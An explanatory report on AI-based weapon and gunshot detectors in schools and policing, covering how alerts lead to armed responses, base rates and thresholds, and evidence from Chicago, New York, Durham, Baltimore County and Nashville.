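# Automated threat detection as grounds for armed response

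## What these systems are and how an alert becomes force

On December 9, 2025, camera software from the company ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet as a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school went into lockdown, and armed police hurried there to look for a man with a rifle but found the student with the clarinet, according to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025).

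The ZeroEyes system is a detector, meaning a sensor with software that identifies possible threats in what the sensor picks up. American schools and police forces now use detectors that examine camera feeds, pick up the sound of gunfire or scan people as they walk through a door. Since 1980, the US Navy has had one that aims and fires a gun. A detector sends an alert when its score for something passes a set threshold. The alert can cause harm only through the response people have arranged to follow it, which may come from an officer with a drawn pistol or a machine that can use force.

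### Five steps from sensor to response

The chain runs through sensing, classification, human review, relay and response. The Oviedo alert went through all five within minutes.

Software can only classify what the sensor records, so sensing limits every later step. In January 2025 a 17-year-old shot and killed a classmate at Antioch High School in Nashville, which had gun-detecting software on its cameras. The software raised no alert because the shooter was too far from the cameras for them to pick up the weapon. This was a missed threat, meaning a real threat at the scene that produces no alert.

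Classification turns the recording into a score. Developers usually train the software on large collections of samples, such as pictures of people holding guns, and the score measures how closely the new image or sound matches them. Somebody must choose the threshold, which is the score needed to trigger an alert. A low threshold catches more real weapons but also produces more false alerts, in which the reported threat is absent.

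Staff who set a weapons scanner's sensitivity are choosing whether to miss more weapons or raise more false alarms. In a case against Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, alleged that the company's scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity. At higher settings it detected more of them, but the false positive rate rose as high as 50%, according to the summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Evolv settled, so these remain allegations. The commission's filing also describes a student who carried a seven-inch knife through an Evolv scanner at a New York school in October 2022, after which the school raised the sensitivity, Gizmodo reported.

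In most systems, a human reviewer then looks at the alert and passes it on or cancels it. ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers, many of them former soldiers or police officers. At Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland, which uses a rival camera system called Omnilert, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images first, according to *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026). The district's safety staff then validate or cancel each alert and call the police only if they validate it, according to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

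Reviewers often have little evidence to judge. For a suspected gunshot, the recording may run from two seconds before the sound to four seconds after it, according to *Police Technology*, a guide from ICJIA, an Illinois state research body. Some gunshot systems omit human review, which adds a significant delay for a system meant to be fast. *Gunshot Detection* (Mares 2022), a guide for police departments, puts the delay at a few seconds for a fully automated system and about a minute for one with human review.

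The reviewer then relays the alert, usually through a dispatcher, to whoever will act on it. Each person in the line shortens or rewords the message. The first report from Oviedo described a man in camouflage with a weapon in the position of a shouldered rifle. Dispatchers went back to the image and told an officer that the rifle might be a band instrument, but he had already begun searching classrooms. Other corrections fail altogether. The Baltimore Banner reported that police at Kenwood High School in Maryland drew their guns on a student holding a bag of chips after reviewers had cancelled the alert. Part of the relay may be automated. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Frequently Asked Questions* describes alerts that appear on a screen in the emergency call center within 60 seconds of the shot, and the company also offers links that point cameras at the location and send the location to drones.

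The last step is the response, in which an armed responder is sent to the scene because of an alert. In Oviedo, the responding officer went to the band room, where students were hiding, questioned the boy and took no further action. The incident ended well because the officer had a few minutes and a corrected description, and checked the situation himself.

### The main kinds of detector

Gun-detecting cameras are usually ordinary security cameras connected to software that searches the video for objects that look like firearms, so they cannot detect a gun hidden in a bag or under a coat. Baltimore County alone connected more than 7,000 cameras to software from Omnilert, and another vendor, ZeroEyes, has customers in 48 states.

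Gunshot detection systems use a network of microphones to pick up a shot after it has been fired. The sound travels at about 1,125 feet per second, so a microphone 1,125 feet farther from the gun than another registers it a second later. Software uses several of these time differences to calculate where the shot came from, and a separate program sorts gunfire from fireworks and backfiring cars. Mares notes that this program sometimes mistakes other noises for gunfire and sometimes misses real gunfire, that wind, thunder and rain can drown out a shot, and that the error rate in actual use is hard to establish.

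Walk-through scanners are meant to find concealed objects that cameras cannot see. Evolv's scanner surrounds each person with a low-frequency electromagnetic field and estimates the size, shape and composition of the objects they carry. Its selling point is that visitors don't have to take off their coats or empty their pockets.

Armed forces rely more on radar, which finds objects at long range and measures their position and speed. They add video or infrared cameras to show what the objects are. The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimeter gun on US warships. Its current version also has an electro-optic sensor, in effect a stabilized camera, for use against small boats, helicopters and drones, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021).

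Developers keep introducing new types of detector and often test them in schools. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania agreed to help train one called Wi-AI, then disabled it after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

### Three arrangements for using force

The same alert can lead to very different things, depending on who or what stands at the end of the chain.

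In the most common arrangement, armed people respond to an alert in person, as in Oviedo. The alert determines where they go and what they expect to find, but they see the place themselves before anyone uses force, and they can talk to the person in front of them.

In other systems, an alert launches or cues a machine that a remote operator directs or supervises from another place, seeing the scene only through its sensors. Such a machine is a remotely supervised system as long as a person directs it, approves its use of force or can stop it. Pilots in Austin, Texas, for instance, fly drones with pepper spray and strobe lights through school hallways in Colorado, Florida and Georgia, according to CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026). Pepper spray is less-lethal force, which is meant to stop a person without killing but can still injure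 or kill.

The remaining possibility is an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The Phalanx gun can search for, evaluate, track and fire on an incoming missile without anyone choosing the target. But *Last line of defense*, a page from its manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations on the newer version that let operators see and identify a target before engagement. The same gun can therefore operate autonomously or not, depending on how its crew runs it, so judging such a system requires knowing the operating procedure as well as the equipment.

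### Detecting an object and judging a threat

An anti-ship missile flying at a warship is an unusual target because recognising it nearly settles whether it is a threat, since there is no innocent reason for a missile to be there. People carry objects for all sorts of reasons. A detector can recognise an object, a sound or a pattern, but whether anyone should use force depends on what a person is about to do, which the image does not show. Baltimore County's school district tells parents that all alerts "are based on objects, not individuals." The district means to reassure them that the software does not single people out, but the statement also implies that the software does not assess what a person is about to do.

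The software, the reviewer and the responder may each in turn mistake a child's toy gun for a real one, because its maker designed it to look like a weapon. Matthews notes that replica weapons caused some of the alerts in Baltimore County. Better cameras would resolve some of these cases, but a good replica held by a child at the far end of a corridor will probably look real on any camera.

Lawful gun owners are a harder case. Suppose a camera covers a street in a state that allows people to carry firearms openly, and a man walks past with a rifle on his way home from a shooting range. The software would correctly report a gun, so making it more accurate would not prevent the alert.

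On video, a plain-clothes officer running towards a shooter with a drawn pistol looks much like a second attacker, and the responders summoned by the alert may shoot the officer. Detectors also do not find such weapons reliably. According to Gizmodo, the commission's filing against Evolv includes an off-duty officer whose gun the scanners missed and a student whose lunchbox set off the alarm. A scanner that identified both objects correctly would still have flagged the officer as the threat.

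These cases affect how a buyer should read a vendor's figures. ZeroEyes told The Washington Post that its product had detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years. That total does not show how many of the weapons were carried by someone who meant to shoot, and how many by guards, police officers or hunters. Whether an alert counts as false also depends on its wording. For the off-duty officer, an alert that reads "gun" is true, but one that reads "active shooter" is false. A responder told to expect an active shooter will also arrive in a different frame of mind from one told only about a gun.

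The clarinet case is less silly and more instructive than the headlines suggested. The boy wore camouflage and a tactical vest and held the instrument like a shouldered rifle, according to a police report that WKMG News 6 obtained for *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet, put a Seminole County* (2025). Kylee Ciullo, a parent, complained that the school's letter to families left out the clothing, which led people to joke about tubas. She thought the system had done its job. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, said the image strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad."

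Ciullo is right that the reviewer had more to go on than a clarinet. But Alaimo's phrase describes an intention, which the reviewer had to infer from a costume and a pose. The reviewer, who was looking at the image for ZeroEyes, did not know that the school was holding a Christmas-themed dress-up day and that the boy had come as a military character from the film *Red One*. People at the school could have known this, but the reviewer had no obvious way to find out.

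Evidence of this sort is a weak signal, meaning that it leaves a real threat unlikely, or much less likely than the planned response assumes. The second part of the definition matters most in practice. The picture from Oviedo was ample reason to telephone the front office and ask who was in the hallway, but it left a real threat much less likely than the lockdown and armed search assumed. Whether an alert is good enough therefore depends on the response it is meant to trigger.

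### The case for early warning

People have a serious reason to buy these systems, because active-shooter attacks are often over within minutes. The FBI studied American attacks from 2000 to 2013 and could establish how long 64 of them lasted. Of those, 44 ended in five minutes or less, according to ABC13's *Active-Shooter Cases Spike at a 'Troubling' Rate*, and 23 of the 44 ended in two minutes or less, according to the study as quoted by Active Response Training. Of all the incidents in the study, 60% ended before police arrived, according to a passage reproduced in ALICE Training's *2014 FBI Study on Active Shooters* (2015). These figures are old, but the FBI still counted 34 attacks in 2025, up from 24 the year before, according to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) FBI Report* (2026).

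Thirty seconds of warning matters a great deal when an attack lasts two minutes. A camera that detects a rifle in the parking lot gives teachers time to lock their doors before the first shot, which no emergency call from inside the building can do. A gunshot microphone detects an attack only after the shooting starts, but the wounded don't have to wait for someone to find a phone and explain where they are. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) reports that one district's system identified six real firearms. Alaimo defends the Oviedo alert by arguing that sending the police was better than not sending them, and that the officials who buy the product want to hear about anything that raises "a fraction of a doubt."

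The same figures also weaken part of the argument. If most attacks end before the police arrive, an alert that brings them only somewhat sooner will often still be too late, and most of its value lies in getting doors locked. Sellers of armed drones base their case on this delay. The company behind the drones at Deltona High School in Florida aims to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). A drone that arrives that fast also leaves very little time for anyone to notice a false alarm, such as a clarinet mistaken for a rifle.

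Alaimo's reasoning holds as long as a false alert does little harm. Amanda Klinger, who directs operations at the Educator's School Safety Network, told The Washington Post that false alerts can do a lot of harm, because staff who have sat through several false alarms stop taking them seriously and armed officers who enter a school expecting a shooter are themselves dangerous. How that harm compares with the lives a true alert might save depends on how many false alerts there are for each true one.

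## Working out how likely an alert is to be a real threat

The number of false alerts for each true one depends mostly on how rare the threat is. The base rate is the share of things the detector examines that are real threats. The detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alert, and its false-alert rate is the share of harmless things that trigger one. A buyer who knows the hit rate and false-alert rate but not the base rate cannot tell whether most alerts will be real or almost none.

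### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, an eighteenth-century theorem about how evidence should change a probability, combines the three. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false-alert rate)

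The fraction in brackets measures how strong the alert is as evidence. If a detector is as likely to flag a harmless thing as a real threat, the fraction is 1 and the alert is not evidence of a threat.

In an invented school district, cameras record one real gun in every million sightings, where a sighting is one person carrying one object past one camera. The software catches 95% of real guns and raises an alert for one harmless sighting in 1,000. An alert is therefore 950 times as likely for a real gun as for a harmless object (0.95 ÷ 0.001), so it multiplies the odds of a gun by 950. Although that is strong evidence, the odds started at about 1 to a million, so they rise only to about 1 to 1,050.

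Counting alerts gives the same answer. In a million sightings, one is of a real gun, which triggers an alert 95% of the time, and the rest produce about 1,000 false alerts. About one alert in 1,050 is therefore real, a predictive value of roughly 0.1%.

The example probably overstates the share of alerts that are real. If a school has 1,000 students who each pass ten cameras a day, the software examines 10,000 sightings a day and raises about ten false alerts. A school year of 180 days produces 1.8 million sightings. At the invented base rate, nearly two guns a year would appear in every such school, which is surely more than most schools have. If only one sighting in ten million showed a gun, about one alert in 10,500 would be real.

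The base rate can also change within minutes. Suppose a witness reports a gunman in the building, and one in 100 sightings there is now likely to show a gun. The same alert from the same camera would then have a 91% chance of being real. A rule that treats every alert alike doesn't take into account what else people at the scene know.

Buyers should also ask whether a false-alert rate is per frame or per some other unit, because a brochure may say only "one in 1,000". If that means one false alert per 1,000 frames, software that examines ten frames a second would raise a false alert every 100 seconds on average.

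### Adding reviewers

A reviewer is a second test, so the same multiplication applies. Suppose the reviewer forwards 98% of real alerts and 4% of false ones. This multiplies the odds by 98/4, or 24.5, and raises the chance that an alert shows a real gun from 0.1% to about 2.3%. The reviewer would still forward 40 of the 1,000 false alerts in each million sightings.

A second reviewer with the same skill, working fully independently, multiplies the odds by 24.5 again. The chance that a remaining alert is real rises to about 36%, and fewer than two false alerts are left per million sightings. However, the system misses a few more guns, because each reviewer wrongly cancels 2% of the real alerts. The software and the two reviewers together catch 91% of guns, compared with 95% for the software alone.

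The chance of a real gun rises from 2.3% to 36% only if the two reviewers judge fully independently, meaning that the second is no likelier to pass a false alert because the first one did. Two people who look at the same picture will rarely meet that condition. Suppose that 30 of the 40 false alerts show something that would look like a gun to anyone viewing that frame, and that the other ten got through because the first reviewer was tired or in a hurry. The second reviewer will catch nearly all of the ten but pass all of the 30. The chance of a real gun then rises only to about 3%, and it would not rise at all if all 40 were lookalikes.

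A less accurate check can do better if it uses different evidence. For example, the second person might be a clerk who checks a camera with a different view of the hallway. The clerk confirms only 90% of real guns and wrongly confirms 10% of false alerts, which is worse than the trained reviewer on both counts. But if the clerk's errors are independent of the first reviewer's, the chance of a real gun still rises to about 17%.

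It also matters whether every reviewer must agree or any one of them can act. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), an interim report to the state legislature, notes that no detector in use or under consideration in the state's schools is fully accurate and that a person must check every alert. With camera systems, several people receive and follow up each alert "for redundancy." This makes it less likely that an alert goes unread, but it can also let more false alerts through. According to The Baltimore Banner, 15 people received the alert at Kenwood High School. If 15 people like the invented reviewer all received the same false alert, and any of them could call the police, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would call, compared with 4% for a single reviewer. The true figure would be lower, because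 people who look at the same picture tend to be right or wrong together.

Baltimore County Public Schools tries to avoid this problem by giving the decision to its safety staff and notifying other administrators only "for awareness purposes." But anyone who receives an alert can act on it, as Kenwood's principal did after the safety staff had cancelled it.

### How likely is likely enough

A 2.3% chance of a gun is neither high nor low until someone says what they mean to do about it. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, B the benefit of acting on a real threat and C the harm of acting on a false one. On average, acting brings a benefit of p × B and a harm of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, and rearranging that condition gives the threshold for acting:

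act when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so a council can set the threshold without putting a price on a life. It must decide how many needless armed responses it would accept for each needed one. If it would accept at most four, C is a quarter of B, and it should send officers when the probability of a real threat exceeds 20%.

The ratios below are invented, like the rest of the example.

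| Response | Needless responses accepted, against needed ones | Act when the probability exceeds | What it takes in the invented district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look again | 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | The software's alert alone (0.1%) |
| Lock a door | 100 to 1 | 1% | One reviewer (2.3%) |
| Send armed officers | 4 to 1 | 20% | Two independent reviewers (36%) |
| Fire | 1 to 19 | 95% | Nothing in the example is enough |

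People will disagree about the ratios, and a council can debate them before it buys anything. Their order is much harder to dispute, because a needless shot may kill a child, while checking again wastes only a minute. A single threshold for "responding" therefore makes little sense. The table also shows why the reviewers' independence matters. If both look at the same picture and the probability of a real threat reaches only 3%, the school should lock the door but not send armed officers.

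B is easy to overstate because it is the benefit of acting compared with the next best option, which is seldom to do nothing. If an officer can take cover and watch for another second, the benefit of firing now is only the prevention of whatever harm that second would allow. That may be very little if the person is standing still with an object in one hand, and a great deal if the person is raising a rifle towards a classroom. Ignoring the alternatives can make the threshold for firing unacceptably low. If the formula weighs five lives saved against one innocent person killed, the threshold falls to one in six, and officers firing at that threshold would shoot five innocent people for every attacker.

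Part of the error there is in B. But most people would also object that saving lives elsewhere doesn't simply cancel out the wrong of killing an innocent person, and the formula can reflect that only if someone makes C very large. It also doesn't account for who bears the harm. The whole school benefits from a fast armed response, while the harm of a mistaken one falls on whichever student was holding the object that set off the alert. The formula works best for less drastic responses, such as taking a second look or locking a door, where the possible benefits and harms are ones people weigh against each other every day.

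### Setting the detector's own threshold

The software also has a threshold, and lowering it catches more guns but produces more false alerts. How far to lower it depends on how many extra guns the last reduction catches and how many extra false alerts it adds. Suppose the hypothetical detector has three settings, and that ten million sightings include ten guns.

| Setting | Guns caught, on average | False alerts |
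|---|---|---|
| Strict | 7 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| Loose | 9.9 | 100,000 |

Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 2.5 more guns and adds 9,000 false alerts, or 3,600 for each extra gun. This is worthwhile if an alert only makes a reviewer look at a picture and the district accepts 10,000 needless looks for each needed one. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one adds 225,000 false alerts for each extra gun, far more than the district accepts.

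Suppose the district dismisses its reviewers and sends every alert straight to armed officers. Even the strict setting raises about 143 false alerts for each gun it detects, but the district would accept only four needless dispatches per gun. A threshold that suits one response can be dangerously lax for another, so anyone who changes what follows an alert, for instance by letting it launch a drone, needs to set the threshold again.

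A district can also lower C, the burden of a false alert, without missing more weapons. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reports that officials in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tell students to hold their laptops above their heads as they pass the scanners, so that staff can see more easily what triggered them.

### The Baltimore County figures

Few districts have published figures that allow even part of this calculation. Baltimore County is an exception because Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated its Omnilert cameras after the Kenwood incident. According to Matthews, the office found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts the company then forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify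 the police. The Baltimore Banner also reported the second figure, but not the first, and put the number of alerts sent to staff in the thousands.

If both figures cover the same alerts, about 400 of every 10,000 flags reached the district and fewer than four needed the police. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 forwarded alerts, the software raised at least 50,000 flags in two years.

The district says it connected more than 7,000 cameras, so 50,000 flags in two years would be only about seven per camera, or one every three or four months. The real number may be several times higher, but even then each camera would flag nothing on most days. Guns in schools are so rare that nearly all the flags can be harmless even if the software seldom makes mistakes.

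The four students whom police stopped at Kenwood sued Omnilert, the county and the school board on November 17, 2026, according to *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. Their complaint cites the inspector general for the claim that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. Matthews points out that this goes further than the inspector general's finding. The inspector general counted how often staff needed to notify the police, not how often the software mistook something else for a gun. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, and others may have shown a school police officer's own pistol. The software may therefore have been right about the object in some of the alerts that staff didn't need to report to the police, but the published percentages don't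 show how many.

The percentages also don't measure how many guns the detector missed. They are calculated only from alerts, so a detector that overlooked half the guns in the county's schools could have produced the same figures. And they are based on what staff decided, so if someone wrongly dismissed a real gun, that alert would be counted as one that did not need the police.

Even so, the students' lawyers use the right number for their main complaint, which is about the armed response. Someone deciding whether to send officers needs to know how often they turn out to be needed after a forwarded alert. In Baltimore County, that is less than once in a hundred, under a twentieth of the 20% threshold in the invented example. A forwarded alert would justify sending officers by itself only if a council accepted at least 99 needless armed dispatches for each needed one. The district's rule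 that its safety staff must validate an alert first implies that an alert alone is not enough.

The figures also complicate the invented example's suggestion that a second look at the same picture adds little. Omnilert's monitoring staff had already looked at the forwarded alerts, yet the district's safety staff found that more than 99% of them did not need the police. Omnilert's staff probably pass on anything doubtful, since a missed gun would be a disaster for the company and a false alert does it little harm. The district's staff also know their schools, and they answer a different question, which is whether the police are needed. A second reviewer who knows more or applies a stricter standard can evidently remove many false alerts, even from the same images. Hiring another person to repeat the first reviewer's task would not achieve this.

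### What a 90% score would have to mean

According to Matthews, the students allege in their lawsuit that the software gave a 90% probability that a firearm was present at Kenwood. The allegation raises a question about any detector that attaches a percentage to its alerts. How can a score be 90% when fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts need the police?

A score is calibrated if about 90% of the alerts that score 90% turn out to show a gun, and likewise for other scores. If most forwarded alerts in Baltimore County had scored about 90%, and the scores were calibrated, roughly 900 of every 1,000 would have shown a gun. It is hard to believe that staff would have needed the police for fewer than ten of them. Either such high scores were rare, and those alerts may have been much more likely than average to show a gun, or the score could not be read as the probability of a gun.

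A score can go wrong in this way even when the software is good at telling guns from other objects, because the score depends on how many of the training pictures showed guns. If half of them did, the software in effect starts from even odds, and a score of 90% means that the picture has multiplied the odds of a gun by nine, to 9 to 1. In a school where one sighting in a million shows a gun, the same picture leaves a chance of about nine in a million. The invented detector's alerts, which multiply the odds by 950, would score 99.9% on this scale, but only about one in 1,050 would be real. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate where the camera is installed. Some scores are not meant as probabilities and only rank how closely an image resembles the training pictures.

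A district can check a vendor's score against its own records by counting how many past alerts that scored about 90% involved a real gun. A few alerts can be enough to show that the score is wrong. If 90% of these alerts really involved a gun, three in a row without one would happen by chance only once in 1,000 times, and ten in a row only once in ten billion. Estimating the true rate takes far more alerts because real guns are so rare. After 300 such alerts without a gun, the district could conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%.

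The count would also be more useful to reviewers than the raw score. A reviewer who sees "90%" beside a blurred picture has good reason to expect a gun. If they saw instead that four of the last 1,000 alerts with this score showed a gun, they would know to look again before sending anyone.

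## Judging the evidence on detectors already in use

Most buyers must decide before they have their own records, so they rely on other people's figures, which can differ widely. In 2021 SoundThinking said that ShotSpotter, its network of gunshot microphones, was 97% accurate, while Chicago's inspector general found evidence of a gun crime after only about 9% of its alerts, according to Campus Safety's *Accuracy of ShotSpotter Gunshot Detection in Question* (2021).

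The 97% and 9% figures could both be right. A system can reach 97% if every alert counts as correct until somebody reports a mistake, and officers who find an empty street often can't tell whether the alert was mistaken. The inspector general's 9% is the share of alerts for which officers documented a gun crime.

Counts of a detector's results can also vary widely depending on who did the counting. SoundThinking's *The Real Math Behind Detroit's Gunshot Detection Debate* credits the company's Detroit system with 373 arrests in 2024 alone. The city's police chief has given a figure of 256, and researchers who obtained the department's own data counted two, according to BridgeDetroit. The counts probably cover different periods. They may also use different criteria for linking an arrest to an alert, such as catching the shooter at the scene or matching a shell casing to a gun months later.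 School detectors have no official count to compare with the makers' figures, because no federal agency tracks their use, as Education Week (2026) reported.

### Gunshot alerts in Chicago and New York

From January 2020 to May 2021, Chicago police answered 50,176 ShotSpotter alerts, each for a sound that a company reviewer had already judged to be probable gunfire. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, compared these alerts with officers' reports. Officers reported a crime likely to involve a gun in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Only 1,056 alerts matched a documented stop of a person, and officers recovered a gun in 152 of those cases.

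These numbers are imprecise. Officers recorded no outcome for 8,346 alerts. The analysts left duplicate records in the count, and the dispatch database had tagged a similar number of ShotSpotter records, 8,379, as duplicates. Many of the alerts with no outcome may therefore be duplicates, in which case 10.9% is the fairer figure. Some stops are probably missing too, because another 1,366 stop reports mentioned ShotSpotter but didn't match any alert.

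New York's police define success more broadly, counting an alert as a confirmed shooting if they find a weapon, casings, video, a victim or a witness, make an arrest, or receive a 911 call about it. Even so, they confirmed only 8% to 20% of alerts in the eight months of 2022 and 2023 that auditors sampled for the New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*.

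Yet ShotSpotter met its contractual target of 90% in every borough except Manhattan in 2022. The contract scored it with this formula:

score = alerts sent ÷ (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alerts raise the company's score on this measure. In February 2022 it sent 105 alerts for Manhattan and failed to report 30 shootings that police learned about in other ways, so it scored 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. It could have reached 90% by catching more of the 30 shootings or by sending another 165 alerts for fireworks, since 270 ÷ 300 is 90%. The comptroller later refused to register a renewal of the contract because the renewal broke procurement rules, and repeated that the terms encouraged over-reporting and carried no penalty for false alerts, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*.

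### What an unconfirmed alert means

In June 2023, New York police answered 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%) as shootings and found that 47 (5%) had another cause, such as firecrackers. The other 771 (82%) were unconfirmed, meaning officers found too little evidence to tell.

SoundThinking objected that the audit used the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. The police department told the auditors that it can confirm only shootings that leave evidence, and that later investigation may confirm more. The objection is fair because missing shell casings don't prove that an alert was false. Revolvers keep their casings, a shot fired from a car may leave them on the seat, and people pick them up. SoundThinking puts the casing recovery rate in Detroit at only about 12%.

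The share of New York's June alerts that came from real gunfire could therefore be anything from 13% to 95%. The department could narrow that range by following up a random sample of unconfirmed alerts for a few months, but it doesn't track whether later evidence confirms an alert.

Officers responding to an alert also need to know whether anyone dangerous is still there. If a man fires twice into the air and drives off, the alert is correct, but officers who arrive four minutes later will find only neighbors. Officers found no evidence of a shooting at most of the places they went to, whether or not the noise was gunfire. An alert can therefore be strong evidence of a gunshot but weak evidence that the people still there are dangerous.

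Unconfirmed alerts also distort estimates of how much gunfire goes unreported. SoundThinking argues that about 90% of Detroit's gunfire goes unreported, so police would never respond to it without microphones. If that figure treats every alert as gunfire, it counts false alerts as unreported shootings. In New York, 33 of June's 122 confirmed shootings (27%) had no matching 911 call. That percentage probably understates how much gunfire goes unreported, because a 911 call is one of the things that can confirm a shooting.

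### Shootings the microphones missed

Measuring how many shootings a detector misses requires a record of shootings that doesn't depend on the detector. *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* (2024), by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University's law school, used shootings in which someone was wounded or killed. There were 52 in the pilot area in Durham, North Carolina, over 12 months. ShotSpotter sent alerts for 26, and people called 911 about 50, so an alert can have been the only notification for at most two. The system is designed mainly for outdoor gunfire, so any of these shootings that happened indoors would be an unfair test of it.

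The New York figures allow a rougher estimate. If police confirmed a fifth of Manhattan's 105 alerts in February 2022, matching the best citywide month in the auditors' sample, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30. That is a hit rate of about 41%, compared with its contractual score of 78% that month. February was Manhattan's worst month that year, which the company blamed on noise, dense buildings and the type of construction in Harlem. The contract's target also excluded indoor shots, silenced guns and ammunition of .25 caliber or smaller, including that used in the common .22 pistol.

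### Response times and victims reached

The microphones seem to save time. In June 2023, New York officers reached the scene of a ShotSpotter alert in 3 minutes 50 seconds on average, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds for a 911 call about shots outdoors. Both times start when the alert or call comes in. The company takes an average of 43 seconds to send an alert, and the police say callers may hesitate for minutes, so the real saving could be more than 1 minute 38 seconds. In Durham, the median response time fell by 1.2 minutes in the pilot area compared with the rest of the city.

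Researchers haven't shown that gunshot detectors reduce deaths, although reaching a bleeding victim a minute or two sooner can matter. Eric Piza's team at Northeastern University found that ShotSpotter detected gunfire faster and got officers to the scene sooner in Kansas City and Chicago, but did not make the public safer (*ShotSpotter improves detection and response to gunfire, but doesn’t reduce crime*). WBEZ (2024) reported that police seized more guns but did not solve more shootings. Divya Ramjee, who co-wrote a 2026 study of Detroit, told BridgeDetroit that the evidence on lives saved is "inconclusive at best", although some research suggests that ambulances arrive sooner and that police drive more victims to the hospital.

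*Gunshot Detection Technology*, on SoundThinking's website, lists 101 surviving victims whom Oakland found without a 911 call in 2020. That would be a considerable achievement, but it is hard to reconcile with Durham's maximum of two, even allowing for Oakland's larger size and greater number of shootings. The total doesn't show how many of the victims would have died without the alert, or how many a neighbor would have reported a few minutes later.

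The newest evaluations are better designed than the older counts, but they have the same problem with confirming alerts. Olson, Adams and Fulmer (2025), in *Shootings, seizures, and speed*, compared changes in areas of Columbia, South Carolina, that got microphones with changes in areas that didn't, which removes trends common to the whole city. They found a marked rise in detected shootings where the microphones were. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Evaluation of Fayetteville’s ShotSpotter Installation* (2025) likewise found that police in Fayetteville, North Carolina, received many more gunshot notifications over the first 18 months, while 911 calls about gunshots fell citywide. But it reported that gaps in the data on which incidents police had confirmed limited its conclusions, and it made no recommendation on whether to keep the system. Notifications would rise if the microphones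 heard gunfire that nobody reports, but also if they raised many false alerts.

### Why Chicago ended its contract

Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer, with a three-year, $33 million contract covering 100 square miles. Brandon Johnson promised to end the contract when he ran for mayor, arguing that the microphones had not made violent neighborhoods safer, and he let it expire in September 2024. His critics on the city council pointed to gunshot victims who died in the following weeks, according to The Washington Times (2024). Those deaths don't settle whether the microphones made neighborhoods safer, because people also died of gunshots while the system was on.

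The more interesting dispute is about how the alerts affected other people who needed the police. Topper and Ferrazares (2023) studied this using the system's staggered rollout across Chicago's police districts between 2016 and 2022. They concluded that officers answering about 70 alerts a day reached other 911 emergencies later.

If that is right, response times should have improved once the microphones were switched off. Police did reach the most urgent calls an average of 4.2 minutes faster in areas that used to have sensors, according to the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. Johnson cited this as proof that he had been right. But response times also improved about half as much in areas that had never had sensors, so the shutdown can explain only about two of the 4.2 minutes. The analysis also leaves out gunshot calls, where the microphones should have helped most,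 as SoundThinking objected in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures*. Robert Vargas, who wrote the analysis, told a council committee that he hadn't meant to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

Still, one study found that responses slowed when the system arrived, and the other found that they sped up after it left. That makes it more likely that false or fruitless alerts slow down other emergency responses, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In May 2026 Chicago was considering bids from other makers of gunshot detectors, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

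### Cameras and scanners in schools

School cameras and scanners have had much less independent study than the microphones, so most of the evidence on them comes from single incidents and from their manufacturers.

Omnilert, which Baltimore County also uses, missed the Antioch High School shooter in Nashville. The Nashville district had installed the software in all its schools in February 2024, less than a year before the shooting. The district blamed the shooter's distance from the cameras, but Omnilert's chief executive said the gun wasn't visible, according to ABC 17 News. Responding later to a survivor's lawsuit, the company blamed the district's choice of which cameras to connect, WPLN reported. Omnilert also said that the same camera raised an alert when police officers drew their guns after the shooting, which it argued proved the system was fully functional.

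The alert on the officers shows that the software could recognize a gun from that camera, but not how often it would have recognized one held where the shooter stood. The district could have found out before the shooting by having someone walk around the cafeteria with a replica pistol. Instead, after the shooting, it connected more cameras and added a second detection system in its middle and high schools.

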